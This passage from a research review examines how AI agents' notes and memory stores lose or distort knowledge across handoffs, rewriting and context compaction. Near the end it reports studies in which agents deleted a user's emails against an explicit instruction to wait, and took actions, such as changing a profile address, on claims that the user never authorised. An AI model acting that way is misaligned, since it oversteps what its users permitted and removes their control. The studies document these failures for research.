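On the other hand, a memory store can outlast any conversation, and instances with the same weights write every note, so a weaker pull could have much longer to act. Neither the bliss conversations nor the debates show whether it does.

The closest evidence so far comes from a second experiment by Lopez-Sola and colleagues. They placed each finished conversation in the context of a new run and asked unrelated questions. When surveyed about the nature of the world, models described it as safer, better and more alive than they did without the conversation. They also gave safe answers to harmful requests more often, especially after conversations that had ended in bliss. So text from one run can change what a model says about other subjects in the next.

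It is much less clear that bliss was responsible. The conversations that reached it came mostly from different models than those that didn't, so the comparison partly reflects differences between models. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed. The new runs also received complete transcripts, so nobody had to decide whether any of the text was worth keeping in a note.

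An experiment with an actual store would provide better evidence. One could start several stores with notes in different tones, such as warm, curt and hostile, and give a series of instances ordinary work to do between reading and writing. If the notes in all the stores moved towards the same tone, and that tone resembled the model's usual ending in conversation, the conversational results would be a useful guide. Repeating the experiment with a model that ends its conversations differently should then move the notes towards a different tone. As in *TerraLingua*, the comparison group would be instances that can't read any notes. A few more stores could include a short summary of a blissful conversation among their first notes, to measure how many generations its tone lasts once the instances have real work to do.

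## Testing how much acquired knowledge survives a chain of notes

In most of the experiments on style and tone, the instances only had to pass on finished texts. An agent at work has to find something out before it can write it down. If the latest instance in a chain can't explain why the payment tests time out, perhaps no earlier instance worked it out, or one did and left it out of its note. In ordinary work we can't tell which happened, because nobody has a list of what each instance had found out. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by having models explore invented worlds. Each world came with a complete list of its rules, so Liu could check every note against it.

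### Worlds whose rules fit in a short note

Each of the 56 worlds is a small text program with hidden rules. In one *life*, the player reads a screen, replies with one to five short actions and reads the next screen. The life ends when the player reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops everything. Nobody tells the player the goal, but a row of five marks on the screen shows progress. The score is the highest mark reached, from 0 to 5.

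One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps can be off, dim, bright or blinking, and their states show how the player must set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation and earns the first mark. The second button completes the operation only if the dials match the lamps and the player has made one other move first. If three moves pass after the first button without a correct completion, everything stops. Four correct completions light all the marks.

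A player can learn very little of this from a single life. If it presses the first button, turns the left dial three times and then everything stops, it may well blame the dial. In the next life, everything stops just after it presses the second button, so that button looks dangerous too. A reader with the records of both lives can notice that each ended three moves after the first button was pressed, but one with the record of only one life and a note warning against the left dial probably can't.

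Liu designed the worlds so that only knowledge of the rules would help. Each world has 16 layouts with different starting values, and consecutive lives always use different ones, so writing down a sequence of moves is pointless. Objects have random made-up names, so a model can't guess their purpose. A life allows between 13 and 60 moves, and a player who knows the rules needs 55% to 70% of them, so an uninformed player doesn't have enough moves to try everything.

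Each world also has a designer's note that states the rules in at most 300 characters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model in the study, reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with these notes and in 0.6% without them. Several of the notes contained every rule but still failed in testing until someone reworded them, so even a complete note can be hard to act on.

The rules of all the worlds contain 323 facts in total, five to eight per world. To grade a note, a separate model reads it and answers a multiple-choice question about each fact. One option is that the note does not contain the answer, so every fact counts as right, wrong or absent. Two grading models agreed on 91% of the answers.

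### What each comparison isolates

Liu compared six conditions. Two are single lives that mark the bottom and top of the scale, and the other four are sequences of eight lives.

| Condition, with Liu's name for it | What the player receives | What the writer of the next note can read |
|---|---|---|
| No information (Solo) | Nothing | No note |
| Chain of notes (Relay) | The previous note | The previous note and its own life |
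| Notes from the record (Compaction relay) | The previous note | The previous note and the raw record of every life so far |
| Chain with the record (Record relay) | The raw record of all earlier lives | No note |
| One instance (Memory) | Its own full history, in one conversation | No note |
| Full information (Oracle) | The designer's note | No note |

In the three chains, a new instance plays each life. Notes can be at most 300 characters long. The raw record contains screens and actions but not the model's reasoning. All four sequences use the same layouts in the same order. Liu averaged scores over lives 5 to 8, when the players had had time to learn.

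The *handoff loss* is the score of the single instance minus the score of the chain of notes. It is the sum of three differences:

- one instance minus the chain with the record, which is the cost of changing the instance
- the chain with the record minus notes from the record, which is the cost of compressing once
- notes from the record minus the chain of notes, which is the cost of compressing repeatedly

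*Compressing once* means the writer goes back to the record and reduces it to 300 characters. *Compressing repeatedly* means each writer starts from a note that is already compressed and adds one life. The running summaries that many agents use in long tasks are compressed repeatedly.

### The size of the loss

All six models learned less in the chain of notes than a single instance did.

| Model | No information | Chain of notes | One instance | Designer's note | Share of the gain lost |
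|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

The last column gives the handoff loss as a share of the single instance's gain over a player with no information. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 2.45 marks from its own history, and its chain gained 0.64 marks less, a loss of 26%. DeepSeek played only 31 of the worlds in the sequences.

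After eight generations, the chain had reached the level that a single instance reached after about four lives. The figure was between 3.9 and 4.1 lives for four of the models, 3.0 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The chains learned slowly, but their scores were still rising at the end.

### Compressing once and compressing repeatedly

Liu separated the causes of the loss on the ten worlds where each model lost the most. On these worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's chain of notes scored 1.65, while its single instance scored 4.24. Letting each writer read the raw record raised the chain's score to 3.47, recovering 70% of the 2.59 marks lost, even though the next player still received only 300 characters. When players received the record itself, they scored 4.29, so a fresh instance that read about earlier lives did as well as one that had played them.

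GPT-6 Astra recovered 1.08 of its 1.31 lost marks, or 82%, by writing from the record. This may overstate the effect of repeated compression, because Astra's fresh instances scored 0.49 marks higher with the full record than the single instance did. Measured against those fresh instances, compression lost 1.80 marks, 60% of them through repeated compression. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered only 40% of its loss. It lost slightly more from compressing once (0.92 marks) than from compressing repeatedly (0.81), which suggests that it is worse than Astra at summarising a long record.

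Choosing the ten worst worlds probably inflates these results somewhat. Each world had only three chains per model, so some worlds will be among the ten worst because their chains were unlucky, and almost any new set of runs on those worlds would look better. GPT-6.1 Sol's result on all 56 worlds doesn't have this problem. Notes from the record raised its score there from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 61% of the loss.

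The notes also improved. On the 12 worlds Liu graded for GPT-6.1 Sol, late notes written from the record stated 47% of the facts correctly, compared with 24% for ordinary notes. For GPT-6 Astra, on nine worlds, the figures were 54% and 40%.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, found a related effect in running summaries. Their agent worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. At many points in its tasks, they sampled 24 possible next actions and measured how much these differed from what the agent would have done with its full history, with 0 meaning identical behaviour. The difference was 0.149 when the agent had the old summary followed by the raw text of the latest steps, 0.233 when the model had folded those steps into a new summary, and 0.289 when the steps were left out. By this measure, the new summary preserved only about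 40% of the raw steps' influence on the agent's behaviour.

### Longer notes and better instructions

Raising the character limit on notes improved GPT-6.1 Sol's score on its ten worst worlds in the ordinary chain, even though the designer's note fits in 300 characters and writers with the record did much better within that limit. The score rose from 1.65 with 300 characters to 2.48 with 600 and 3.83 with 1,500, but a limit of 3,000 brought no further gain (3.65). Raising the limit to 1,500 made no difference for writers who could read the record.

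Both results make sense if a finished rule takes less space than the observations needed to work it out. A writer with the record can often find the rule and state it briefly. Without the record, a writer may have only a few puzzling events to report, and some of these survive in a longer note until a later instance can interpret them.

Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, give a mathematical example of how much a message's capacity can matter. Their simulated learners estimate the probabilities of three outcomes. Each sees one outcome, updates its belief and passes the result on in a limited number of bits. With fewer than about 7 bits, later generations did worse than the first. Between roughly 7.5 and 10 bits, many chains improved for a while and then levelled off. Above 10, they did nearly as well as with perfect communication.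 More capacity didn't always help, since the twentieth generation did better with no communication than with two or three bits, because messages that small misled learners without informing them. These bits don't translate into characters of a note, but Liu's scores similarly rise steeply and then flatten.

Changing the instructions to the writer helped much less than giving it more room. Liu tried three alternatives with GPT-6.1 Sol on the same ten worlds:

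- Asking it to revise the inherited note, instead of writing a new one, gave 1.98, against 1.65 for the plain request.
- Asking for a ledger of what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what was still open gave 1.57. With 600 characters, the ledger scored 1.95 and the plain request 2.48.
- Asking it to mark which rules it had verified and record what it couldn't explain gave 3.49 with 1,500 characters, against 3.83 for the plain request.

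With ten worlds and one model, the smaller of these differences could be due to chance. But none of the instructions helped nearly as much as reading the record.

The ledger's failure is compatible with Beppu and Griffiths' finding that knowledge accumulates when learners tell each other how plausible each hypothesis is. Passing on odds works in the payment example because every instance already knows the two possible causes. A player in the world with the dials may never have thought of a three-move time limit, and it can't assign odds to an explanation it hasn't thought of. A ledger also uses up characters that could hold observations.

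### Why stronger models lose on harder worlds

For the two strongest models, nearly all the loss occurred in two of Liu's six types of world. In "machine" worlds, such as the one with the dials, players have to work out what an indicator means from several settings. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 2.23 marks there and 0.96 in "craft" worlds, but no more than 0.22 in three of the other types.

The four weaker models lost most in the types of world that the strongest model found easy. In machine worlds they lost only 0.2 to 0.7 marks, because even a single instance with its whole history scored just 1.2 to 1.9, which left little knowledge for a chain to lose.

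There is also little to lose in an easy world, because a writer who can understand it in one life only has to state the answer. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks on average in the 13 worlds where its single instance reached the goal within two lives. It lost 0.62 in the 20 worlds that took three or four lives, and 1.01 in the 23 that took longer or it never solved.

With a stronger model, the loss therefore occurs in worlds that weaker models couldn't learn. The stronger model also loses a smaller share overall in Liu's results, partly because it quickly reaches the maximum score in many of these worlds, so a harder set might show a larger loss. When a developer switches to a better model, old problems may disappear from the notes while the agent takes on harder ones whose causes are again too complicated to find in one session.

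### Chains of people

Liu's design follows an experiment with people. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) arranged 80 participants in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game, and then left a message for the next player. The text box already contained the message they had inherited, which they could edit, extend or delete. Part of their pay depended on how well the next person did.

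The first generation completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before. The median message grew from two sentences to six. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains to people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain and the average individual reached the same highest level after roughly the same number of lives.

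The comparison was less strict than Liu's. The solo players came from an earlier study on a different recruitment site, and they resumed at the level where they had died, while each new member of a chain started from the first level. Tessler and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between the two groups' learning curves across games. This shows that the same games were hard for both groups, but the correlation could be just as high if one group had learned much more slowly.

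Several differences in design could explain why people seemed to lose so little. The human players had two lives per generation, and GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing in worlds that took two lives or fewer. Their messages could also keep growing, and GPT-6.1 Sol's chain recovered 84% of its loss on its ten worst worlds when it had 1,500 characters instead of 300. Liu adds that the human players could pass on a route through a level, whereas Liu's players always faced a new layout.

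The editable text box probably helped preserve knowledge too. Players who did badly tended to change the message less, so a good message often survived a bad player, and the next player could recover. Liu's instruction to revise the old note only slightly improved the score, but with a 300-character limit, a model that follows it still has to delete something to add anything. Testing people in Liu's worlds would be the fairest comparison, but nobody has done it yet.

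Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, repeated the chain with artificial players, using ten generations of two lives each. Performance rose above the first generation's in the eight games that the players hadn't mastered at the start, though later generations sometimes slipped back in two of them. Each player kept 20 candidate sets of rules and tested them against what it saw, using a language model only to translate between rules and advice. Because the candidates were written in the same formal language as the games, the true rules were always among those a player could consider. This advantage over an ordinary language model may be why these chains accumulated knowledge so well.

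### Missing evidence or a pull towards expectations

The theory of iterated learning predicts that a chain drifts towards what its readers already expect, and Liu regards the results as consistent with it. But two kinds of failure can produce similar scores: the model's expectations could replace what earlier instances found, or the chain could never collect enough evidence to find the rules.

Most of Liu's evidence supports the second. When a GPT-6.1 Sol note stated a fact correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases, but a fact absent from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. With the two-state formula for confident and cautious notes, these rates give a long-run share of correct facts of 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11), or 56%. The measured share rose from 30% in the first note to 50% in the fifth and then stayed there. Each note keeps most of the correct facts from the one before,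 but new facts appear so slowly that occasional losses cancel out the gains.

Wrong statements also didn't last as long as correct ones. The next note repeated 60% of them, corrected 16% and dropped the rest. At these rates, a correct fact lasts for about nine notes and a wrong one for about two and a half. If the model's expectations strongly biased the notes towards particular errors, those errors would probably last longer. In late notes, only 6% of the facts were wrong, while nearly half were missing.

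A player whose note doesn't mention time limits will act on whatever it already assumes about them. Omissions can therefore return behaviour to the prior even when everything in the note is true.

The notes are also less accurate where the loss is greatest. On ten such worlds, 16% of the text in GPT-6.1 Sol's late notes stated true rules, 18% made false claims and 65% described events from a single game. On ten worlds without a loss, the figures were 44%, 8% and 48%. Many of the false claims may not show up in the fact-by-fact grades, because the questions cover only the real rules. For example, a false warning about a harmless dial may not answer any of the questions. In one of Liu's examples, the notes in the chain accumulated guesses about what had ended each life, while writers with the record found the rule.

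Guesses of this kind can go uncorrected because those who believe them avoid testing them. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of a stored note that a software interface has failed. An agent that reads the note is less likely to try the interface again, and so misses evidence that the interface now works. In one of Colas and colleagues' games, a person and an artificial player who had received a false warning about harmless green blocks avoided them completely for the first three rounds, while other players touched them five times on average.

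*Is this machine playing?* (2026) shows that such beliefs can hurt performance. Some agents that had spent 30 hours learning and writing memory files performed worse than agents with no experience. One agent had written in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief from a copy of the agent, the copy built significantly taller towers.

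*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) provides a better sign of a pull. The study examined 667 running summaries from an agent in AppWorld for entries that neither the apps' output nor the previous summary supported. Each summary contained about four unsupported entries about decisions and unfinished work, whether it was the first, the second or a later one. Only 20.5% of these reappeared in the next summary, so the model was mostly making new guesses each time, even though its input included the latest part of the record.

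The instructions for writing the summaries encouraged these new guesses, which random loss and selection can't have created. Min and Chen collected 29 sets of such instructions from widely used agent systems, and 21 asked for decisions or next steps. The summaries therefore tended towards one kind of content, unsupported plans, but not necessarily towards the same plan. Min and Chen's figures are upper limits, because the model that checked the entries sometimes missed support that existed.

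A pull towards particular wrong rules is also plausible. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work with a machine that lights up when the right objects are placed on it. Language model agents reliably worked out rules in which either of two objects was enough, but failed when the machine needed both together. The second button in the world with the dials likewise works only when several conditions hold at once. A model biased towards single-cause explanations might keep attributing the effect to one button or one dial. This bias would also hold back a single instance with its whole history, so it wouldn't necessarily add to the handoff loss.

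Liu's data could help settle the question. If independent chains in the same world choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, the model's expectations are probably shaping the notes. One could also start several chains with different false notes and see whether they end with the same false rule. For comparison, a group of instances could each play one life without a note and write down their guesses.

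### From invented worlds to real code

The worlds are small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that the size of the loss carries over to real work. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, studied a single handoff in more realistic conditions. They interrupted agents at 181 points across 75 tasks that involved fixing problems in real software, and had new agents take over. Every successor received the partly changed code and the original task. Some also received the raw record, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed fields such as test results and remaining doubts.

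Successors given the raw record needed 57% to 59% fewer steps than those given only the code, and successors given notes needed 20% to 46% fewer. The effect on success was smaller. The record raised the share of solved tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model, and notes raised it by 1 to 11 points. The gain from notes was statistically significant for only one of the three models. Structured notes did no better overall than free-form ones, much as Liu's ledger did not help.

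In real software, a successor can often rediscover what the notes leave out by rerunning a test or reading the code, so the loss shows up as extra work. Liu's players could explore too, but they had little time in a single life and no description of the task. An agent that works for hours before writing anything may understand far more than they did. It may also have much more space for notes, since a single file in Anthropic's Managed Agents can hold over 300 times as much text as one of Liu's notes.

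Liu's experiment also has easier conditions than a working store in other ways. It covers only eight generations, so it can't show what happens to stores that models rewrite hundreds of times. The records of eight short lives also fit in one context, so each writer could read all of them. In a store with thousands of sessions, someone or something has to choose which records the writer reads before anyone knows which observations belong together.

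## Checking what repeated rewriting does to facts and lessons

Each time a consolidation job runs, it has to decide which observations belong together. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this by having them turn records of past tasks into general lessons, then measuring how well a model performed with those lessons in its context. In the main experiments, the records contained correct solutions, so any bad advice in the lessons had to come from the rewriting.

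### One pass, groups and streams

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to consolidate the same records:

- In *one-pass* consolidation, the model reads all the records together and writes the lessons in a single step.
- In *grouped* consolidation, it does this separately for each type of task, and the results go into one store.
- In *streaming* consolidation, it reads a few records at a time and updates the lessons it has already written. By then it no longer has the earlier records, only the lessons it drew from them.

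Most working agents need some form of streaming, because new sessions keep arriving. Anthropic's dreams amount to streaming with large batches if each dream starts from the output of the last one.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, grouped lessons worked better than lessons drawn from all the task types at once. Streaming did worst, with a success rate 17 to 38 percentage points below that of consolidating the whole pool. GPT-5.4 wrote a good set of grouped lessons, which the much smaller GPT-5 nano then kept updating from the same records. As it did, success fell for all three models that used the lessons, sometimes sharply from one test to the next.

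The most striking result comes from puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The program must pick out certain objects and then change them, for example by recolouring or mirroring them. The puzzles come in six families, based on which objects the program must pick out, such as the largest object or everything inside a frame.

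Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory and had it consolidate lessons from the puzzles' correct solutions. After ten rounds of streaming, it solved only 10 of the 19. With one-pass updates, each of which used all the solutions, it still solved at least 18, even when the update was repeated 50 times.

The results were less dramatic over ten repeat runs, averaging 70.0% for one-pass lessons and 55.8% for streaming. Some of the fall from 100% would probably have happened without any memory, because Zhang and colleagues picked puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, and some of those successes will have been lucky. That selection doesn't explain the 14-point gap between the two methods.

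A larger test used 33 puzzles, each of which GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of its runs without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of streaming and 38.5% after ten. Choosing puzzles this way inflates the no-memory score here too, but it doesn't explain the drop between the first round and the tenth.

Results on individual puzzles changed more than these averages did. After a single round, GPT-5.4 failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. Its average was still 55.1%, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The lessons had made some puzzles easier and others impossible. After ten rounds, it never solved 13 of the 33, and its success rate on the other 20 had dropped to about 64%.

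### Which part of an update does the damage

An update can go wrong because the model loses information when it writes a note, because old notes mislead it while it writes new ones, or because it edits old notes and makes them worse. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues gave 400 puzzles with solutions to GPT-5.4, one at a time, and limited what it could do at each update. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

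| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no notes | 76.6% |

Without any memory, accuracy was 38.6%. Free rewriting, the usual method, raised accuracy by less than 5 points using 400 correct solutions, while the raw records doubled it.

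The first and third rows differ only in whether the model may edit existing notes, so they give the clearest evidence against rewriting. Banning edits raised accuracy by 20.8 points, and by 18.2 points when the model received eight puzzles at a time. In the second row, the model can't delete notes either, so bad ones stay in the store, which may explain the much smaller gain. That gain could also be due to chance, since accuracy under free rewriting had a standard deviation of 6.8 points over ten runs, and the middle three rows have no such measure of spread.

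Hiding the old notes raised the append-only method's score by 20 points, presumably because early mistakes could no longer shape later notes. With eight puzzles per update, the advantage disappeared, and the two versions scored 56% and 58% after 200 puzzles. A model that can't see its old notes can't avoid repeating them, and the version with hidden notes produced nearly five times as many entries and eventually exceeded the context window.

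Much of the remaining gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, may come from putting code into words rather than from writing a note at all. The raw records in the last row contained solutions as program code, and when the researchers gave the model raw records in ordinary language, it scored 70.4%.

Larger batches also helped. With free rewriting, accuracy was 59.0% at 32 puzzles per update and 43.2% at one puzzle per update. In Liu's invented worlds, writers likewise did better when they could go back to the full record.

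Raw records were hard to beat on other tasks as well. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 52% of the time without memory, 91% with the raw records, and 57% to 75% with lessons from three published memory systems. Lessons did better in some cases, such as on AppWorld's simulated apps, where Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with one of these systems and no more than 70% with any selection of raw records. Good lessons can help more than the records they come from, but developers can't assume that a model will write good ones.

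### When agents manage their own memory

In these experiments, the researchers decided when the model had to update its notes. Zhang and colleagues also gave four newer models a general-purpose coding agent and as much reasoning as they could use, and let them freely inspect, revise and delete their memory.

| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
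| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then got worse, with the best results after 32 to 128 steps. At the end, only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without one.

The size of the decline is uncertain. There were 50 test puzzles, so a score can easily be six points too high or too low by chance, and the best of several scores is more likely to be too high. In another comparison, all seven memory systems ended below their own best score in at least one setting. This is weak evidence of decline, because chance can inflate the best score and no system can end above it. Comparing the last column with the first avoids the bias of picking the best score. The four models averaged 42% without memory and 39% after 400 steps, so by then their notes had no measurable value.

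Long contexts alone don't explain the decline. Padding the puzzle prompts with other problems to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 3.6 for GPT-5.4.

In another version of the puzzle experiment, models could keep a raw record, delete it or consolidate it into a lesson. They soon filled the space for raw records and wrote few lessons. When Zhang and colleagues then removed the raw records, leaving only the lessons, accuracy fell back to what it had been without memory.

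### How a correct lesson becomes bad advice

Before a model can write a general lesson, it has to work out which records are examples of the same thing. A model that was free to wait before writing lessons took 71 steps, or 568 puzzles, to get examples from all six puzzle families into its store. When it had to write lessons after every eight puzzles, it often merged different families. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote a lesson for puzzles in which only the objects inside a frame should remain, but added instructions to find an object of the same shape outside the frame and use its colour to mark the centre of the inner object. None of the puzzles worked like that. The model had combined parts of two other families with the one it was working on.

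Even after correct grouping, rewriting can remove the conditions under which a lesson applies. GPT-5 mini took its lesson from a puzzle about recolouring the largest object and rewrote it 50 times. The first version included size as an example of what to measure. In the fiftieth, the instruction was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", with no example. In ALFWorld, lessons about putting objects away misled an agent whose task was to clean an object first.

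This kind of overgeneralisation builds up when one store serves many tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, and used a language model to label the notes. A store carried from task to task collected overgeneralised notes at about five times the rate of stores that started afresh for each task, and worthless notes at about twenty times the rate.

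The third failure comes from narrow experience. When a model repeatedly consolidated puzzles from one family, it still solved those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. It had recorded incidental features the examples shared, such as their layout, instead of the method for solving them.

Evidence of failure can mislead the writer too. In one run, the researchers included failed attempts in the records, hoping GPT-5.4 would use them to remove bad notes. Instead, it treated a line of code that kept appearing in the failed programs as a sign of a hidden rule. Two of the five notes at the end of the run described this rule, which supposedly shifted the strokes of letter-like shapes.

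The 19-puzzle run shows how such errors can combine. After ten passes, the whole store was a single note with instructions to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever was inside. GPT-5.4 then attempted a puzzle that only required removing every object of one colour. Without memory, its program worked on all ten test grids. With the note, its program looked for a frame, erased nearly everything and failed on all ten. The note was accurate for one kind of puzzle, but nothing in it limited its use to that kind.

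GPT-5.4 had not lost the ability to solve such puzzles. Its accuracy with a badly degraded store rose from 47.9% to 66.3% when it was given a prompt, found by automatic search, to treat its notes as tentative hints. Even one bad note can do harm. Agents in a simulated online shop did better after the researchers deleted an entry that had kept them clicking through pages of results instead of buying anything.

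### Plans that turn into facts

Some notes record facts rather than methods. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* uses the term "semantic drift" for the gradual distortion of facts through repeated summaries, and "procedural drift" for the reinforcement of bad methods. Factual errors are harder to notice because a bad method eventually fails a test, whereas a wrong date may go unchallenged for years.

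Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 notes that language models had written about long conversations. They broke each note into separate claims, including any about timing or causes, and checked whether the conversation up to that point supported all of them. Two models judged every claim, and a third settled their disagreements. Human review confirmed 96% of the labels in a sample.

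Of the 391 notes with a clear verdict, 78 contained something that the conversation didn't support. In one note, a woman was actively building a sports academy with the help of a supportive social network. In the conversation, she only hoped to establish an academy, and the remark about her supportive friends was unrelated. Other mistakes came from combining real details incorrectly. According to another note, a man had been learning the violin for four months. He was learning the violin, but the four months referred to how long he had been playing the piano again.

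These errors all arose when a model first wrote the information down. Liu and Zhao also followed notes through four rounds of consolidation and measured how many ended up with a different date for an event, or a different status (planned, uncertain or completed).

| Model | Date changed, at first writing | Date changed, by round 4 | Status changed, at first writing | Status changed, by round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
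| Gemma 4 31B | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

By the fourth round, few notes had both the right date and the right status. Liu and Zhao describe these results as trends rather than effects of rewriting alone, because the selection of notes, the model settings and the amount of conversation each note cited also changed between rounds. The two models are also much smaller than frontier models, so the rates may not apply to a memory store that a frontier model maintains.

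To test how a distorted note affects later answers, Liu and Zhao changed only one note in a model's context. Replacing the correct note with a distorted one raised the share of wrong answers by 84 to 93 percentage points across three models. Removing the note raised failures by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that only that note could answer. Such large effects are unsurprising, because the researchers chose questions whose answers depended on the note. The result does show that the models rarely questioned what they read.

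A later instance may not catch the error even if it checks. Liu and Zhao showed three models relevant parts of the earlier conversation and asked them to judge notes about it. The models accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported notes, and they found combinations of separately plausible facts especially hard to reject.

### Instructions and permissions that disappear

A note that is accurate in every detail can still omit what the agent was not supposed to do. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from a mailbox and told it "don't act until I tell you to". When its context reached 100,000 tokens, the model summarised the session and continued from the summary after a neutral message such as "continue".

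In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before the summary, but it did so in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, compared with 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing.

When the researchers repeated the instruction right after the summary, deletions still occurred in 13 sessions, so the instruction's absence wasn't the only problem. In one example, the summary also described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had only asked for suggestions. This resembles the change from a planned academy to one under construction.

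Wang and colleagues then placed 15 instructions of this kind in long conversations, research sessions and records of agents at work. The summaries kept 17% of them on average. Summaries would probably keep more in ordinary use, because the researchers built many of the contexts by joining separate sessions on similar topics, an average of 128 for the ordinary conversations. They also normally put the instruction at the start, so most of what followed came from other sessions. But summaries of real programming sessions weren't much better, and no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in requests for software changes.

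Summaries of agents' work kept a much smaller share of the instructions when the context was longer. At 10,000 tokens, the best summaries kept about 90%, and this share fell steadily as the context grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed about the same length, so at 100,000 tokens they had to fit ten times as much material into the same space. Most summarisers were more likely to keep instructions that came near the end of the context. Calling an instruction important raised the share kept from 9% to 22% with one summariser and from 24% to 38% with another. Instructions about how to reach an answer were kept least often.

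These tests covered a single summary, but a long task may need dozens. If each summary kept 28.6% of the instructions it received, about 8% would survive two summaries. The real figure could be higher, because an instruction that survives once may be unusually prominent. It could also be lower, because each summary puts the surviving instructions at the start of the new context, where most of the summarisers omitted instructions most often.

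Information about who made a claim can disappear in the same way. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give the example of a third party's report that a user lives in Seattle. If a note records only that the user lives in Seattle, a later instance may change the address in the user's profile, a change that only the user should be able to authorise. Even if the claim is true, the note no longer records the limits on what an agent may do with it.

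Zhan and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one version of each pair, the user stated a claim directly. In the other, the claim came from a source the user never endorsed, such as a document or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested seven models, each with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from existing memory systems. On average, the models left out 74.0% of the unendorsed claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact, and recorded 17.8% with more authority than the source allowed. This last error happened at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions, and the remaining combination kept none of the unendorsed claims.

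The 17.8% figure understates the problem, because a claim that a model leaves out can't gain authority. About two-thirds of the claims that the models kept lost their limits. The proportion was the same when the researchers required the models to include each claim.

Once the limits are gone, later instances can't recover them from the note. When models were given only the bare claim and a request that depended on it, they took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases. They took the same action in 49.4% of cases where the user had authorised it. When the note mentioned the source in words, they still took the forbidden action 40.5% of the time. In the invented notes about payment tests, the final "Rerun until they pass" is an upgrade of this kind because it reads like an order from the team.

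### Whether the changes have a direction

Drift has an attractor only if notes that start out different become more alike, whereas random damage would leave different stores wrong in different ways. Rewritten notes could converge on stating plans as facts even if the model has no preference for facts, because leaving out words is easier than adding the right ones. If a rewrite drops the word "hopes", a note about a woman who hopes to run an academy now says that she runs one. Dropping "according to a colleague" makes a rumour read as fact, and dropping a rule's condition makes the rule apply everywhere. To turn a completed event back into a plan, the writer would have to add something that the note gives no reason to add.

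As with cautious and confident notes, the long-run mix depends on how often plans turn into facts compared with the reverse, and nobody has measured these two rates. Liu and Zhao's published examples include plans that became activities, but their percentages count changes of status in any direction. Zhan and colleagues looked only for gains in authority. For claims that came from the user, they recorded whether the note kept the claim, not whether it demoted it to hearsay. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, flat assertions became more hedged. One could measure both rates by writing matched notes in which the same event is planned, possible or completed, having a model rewrite each many times, and counting the changes in each direction.

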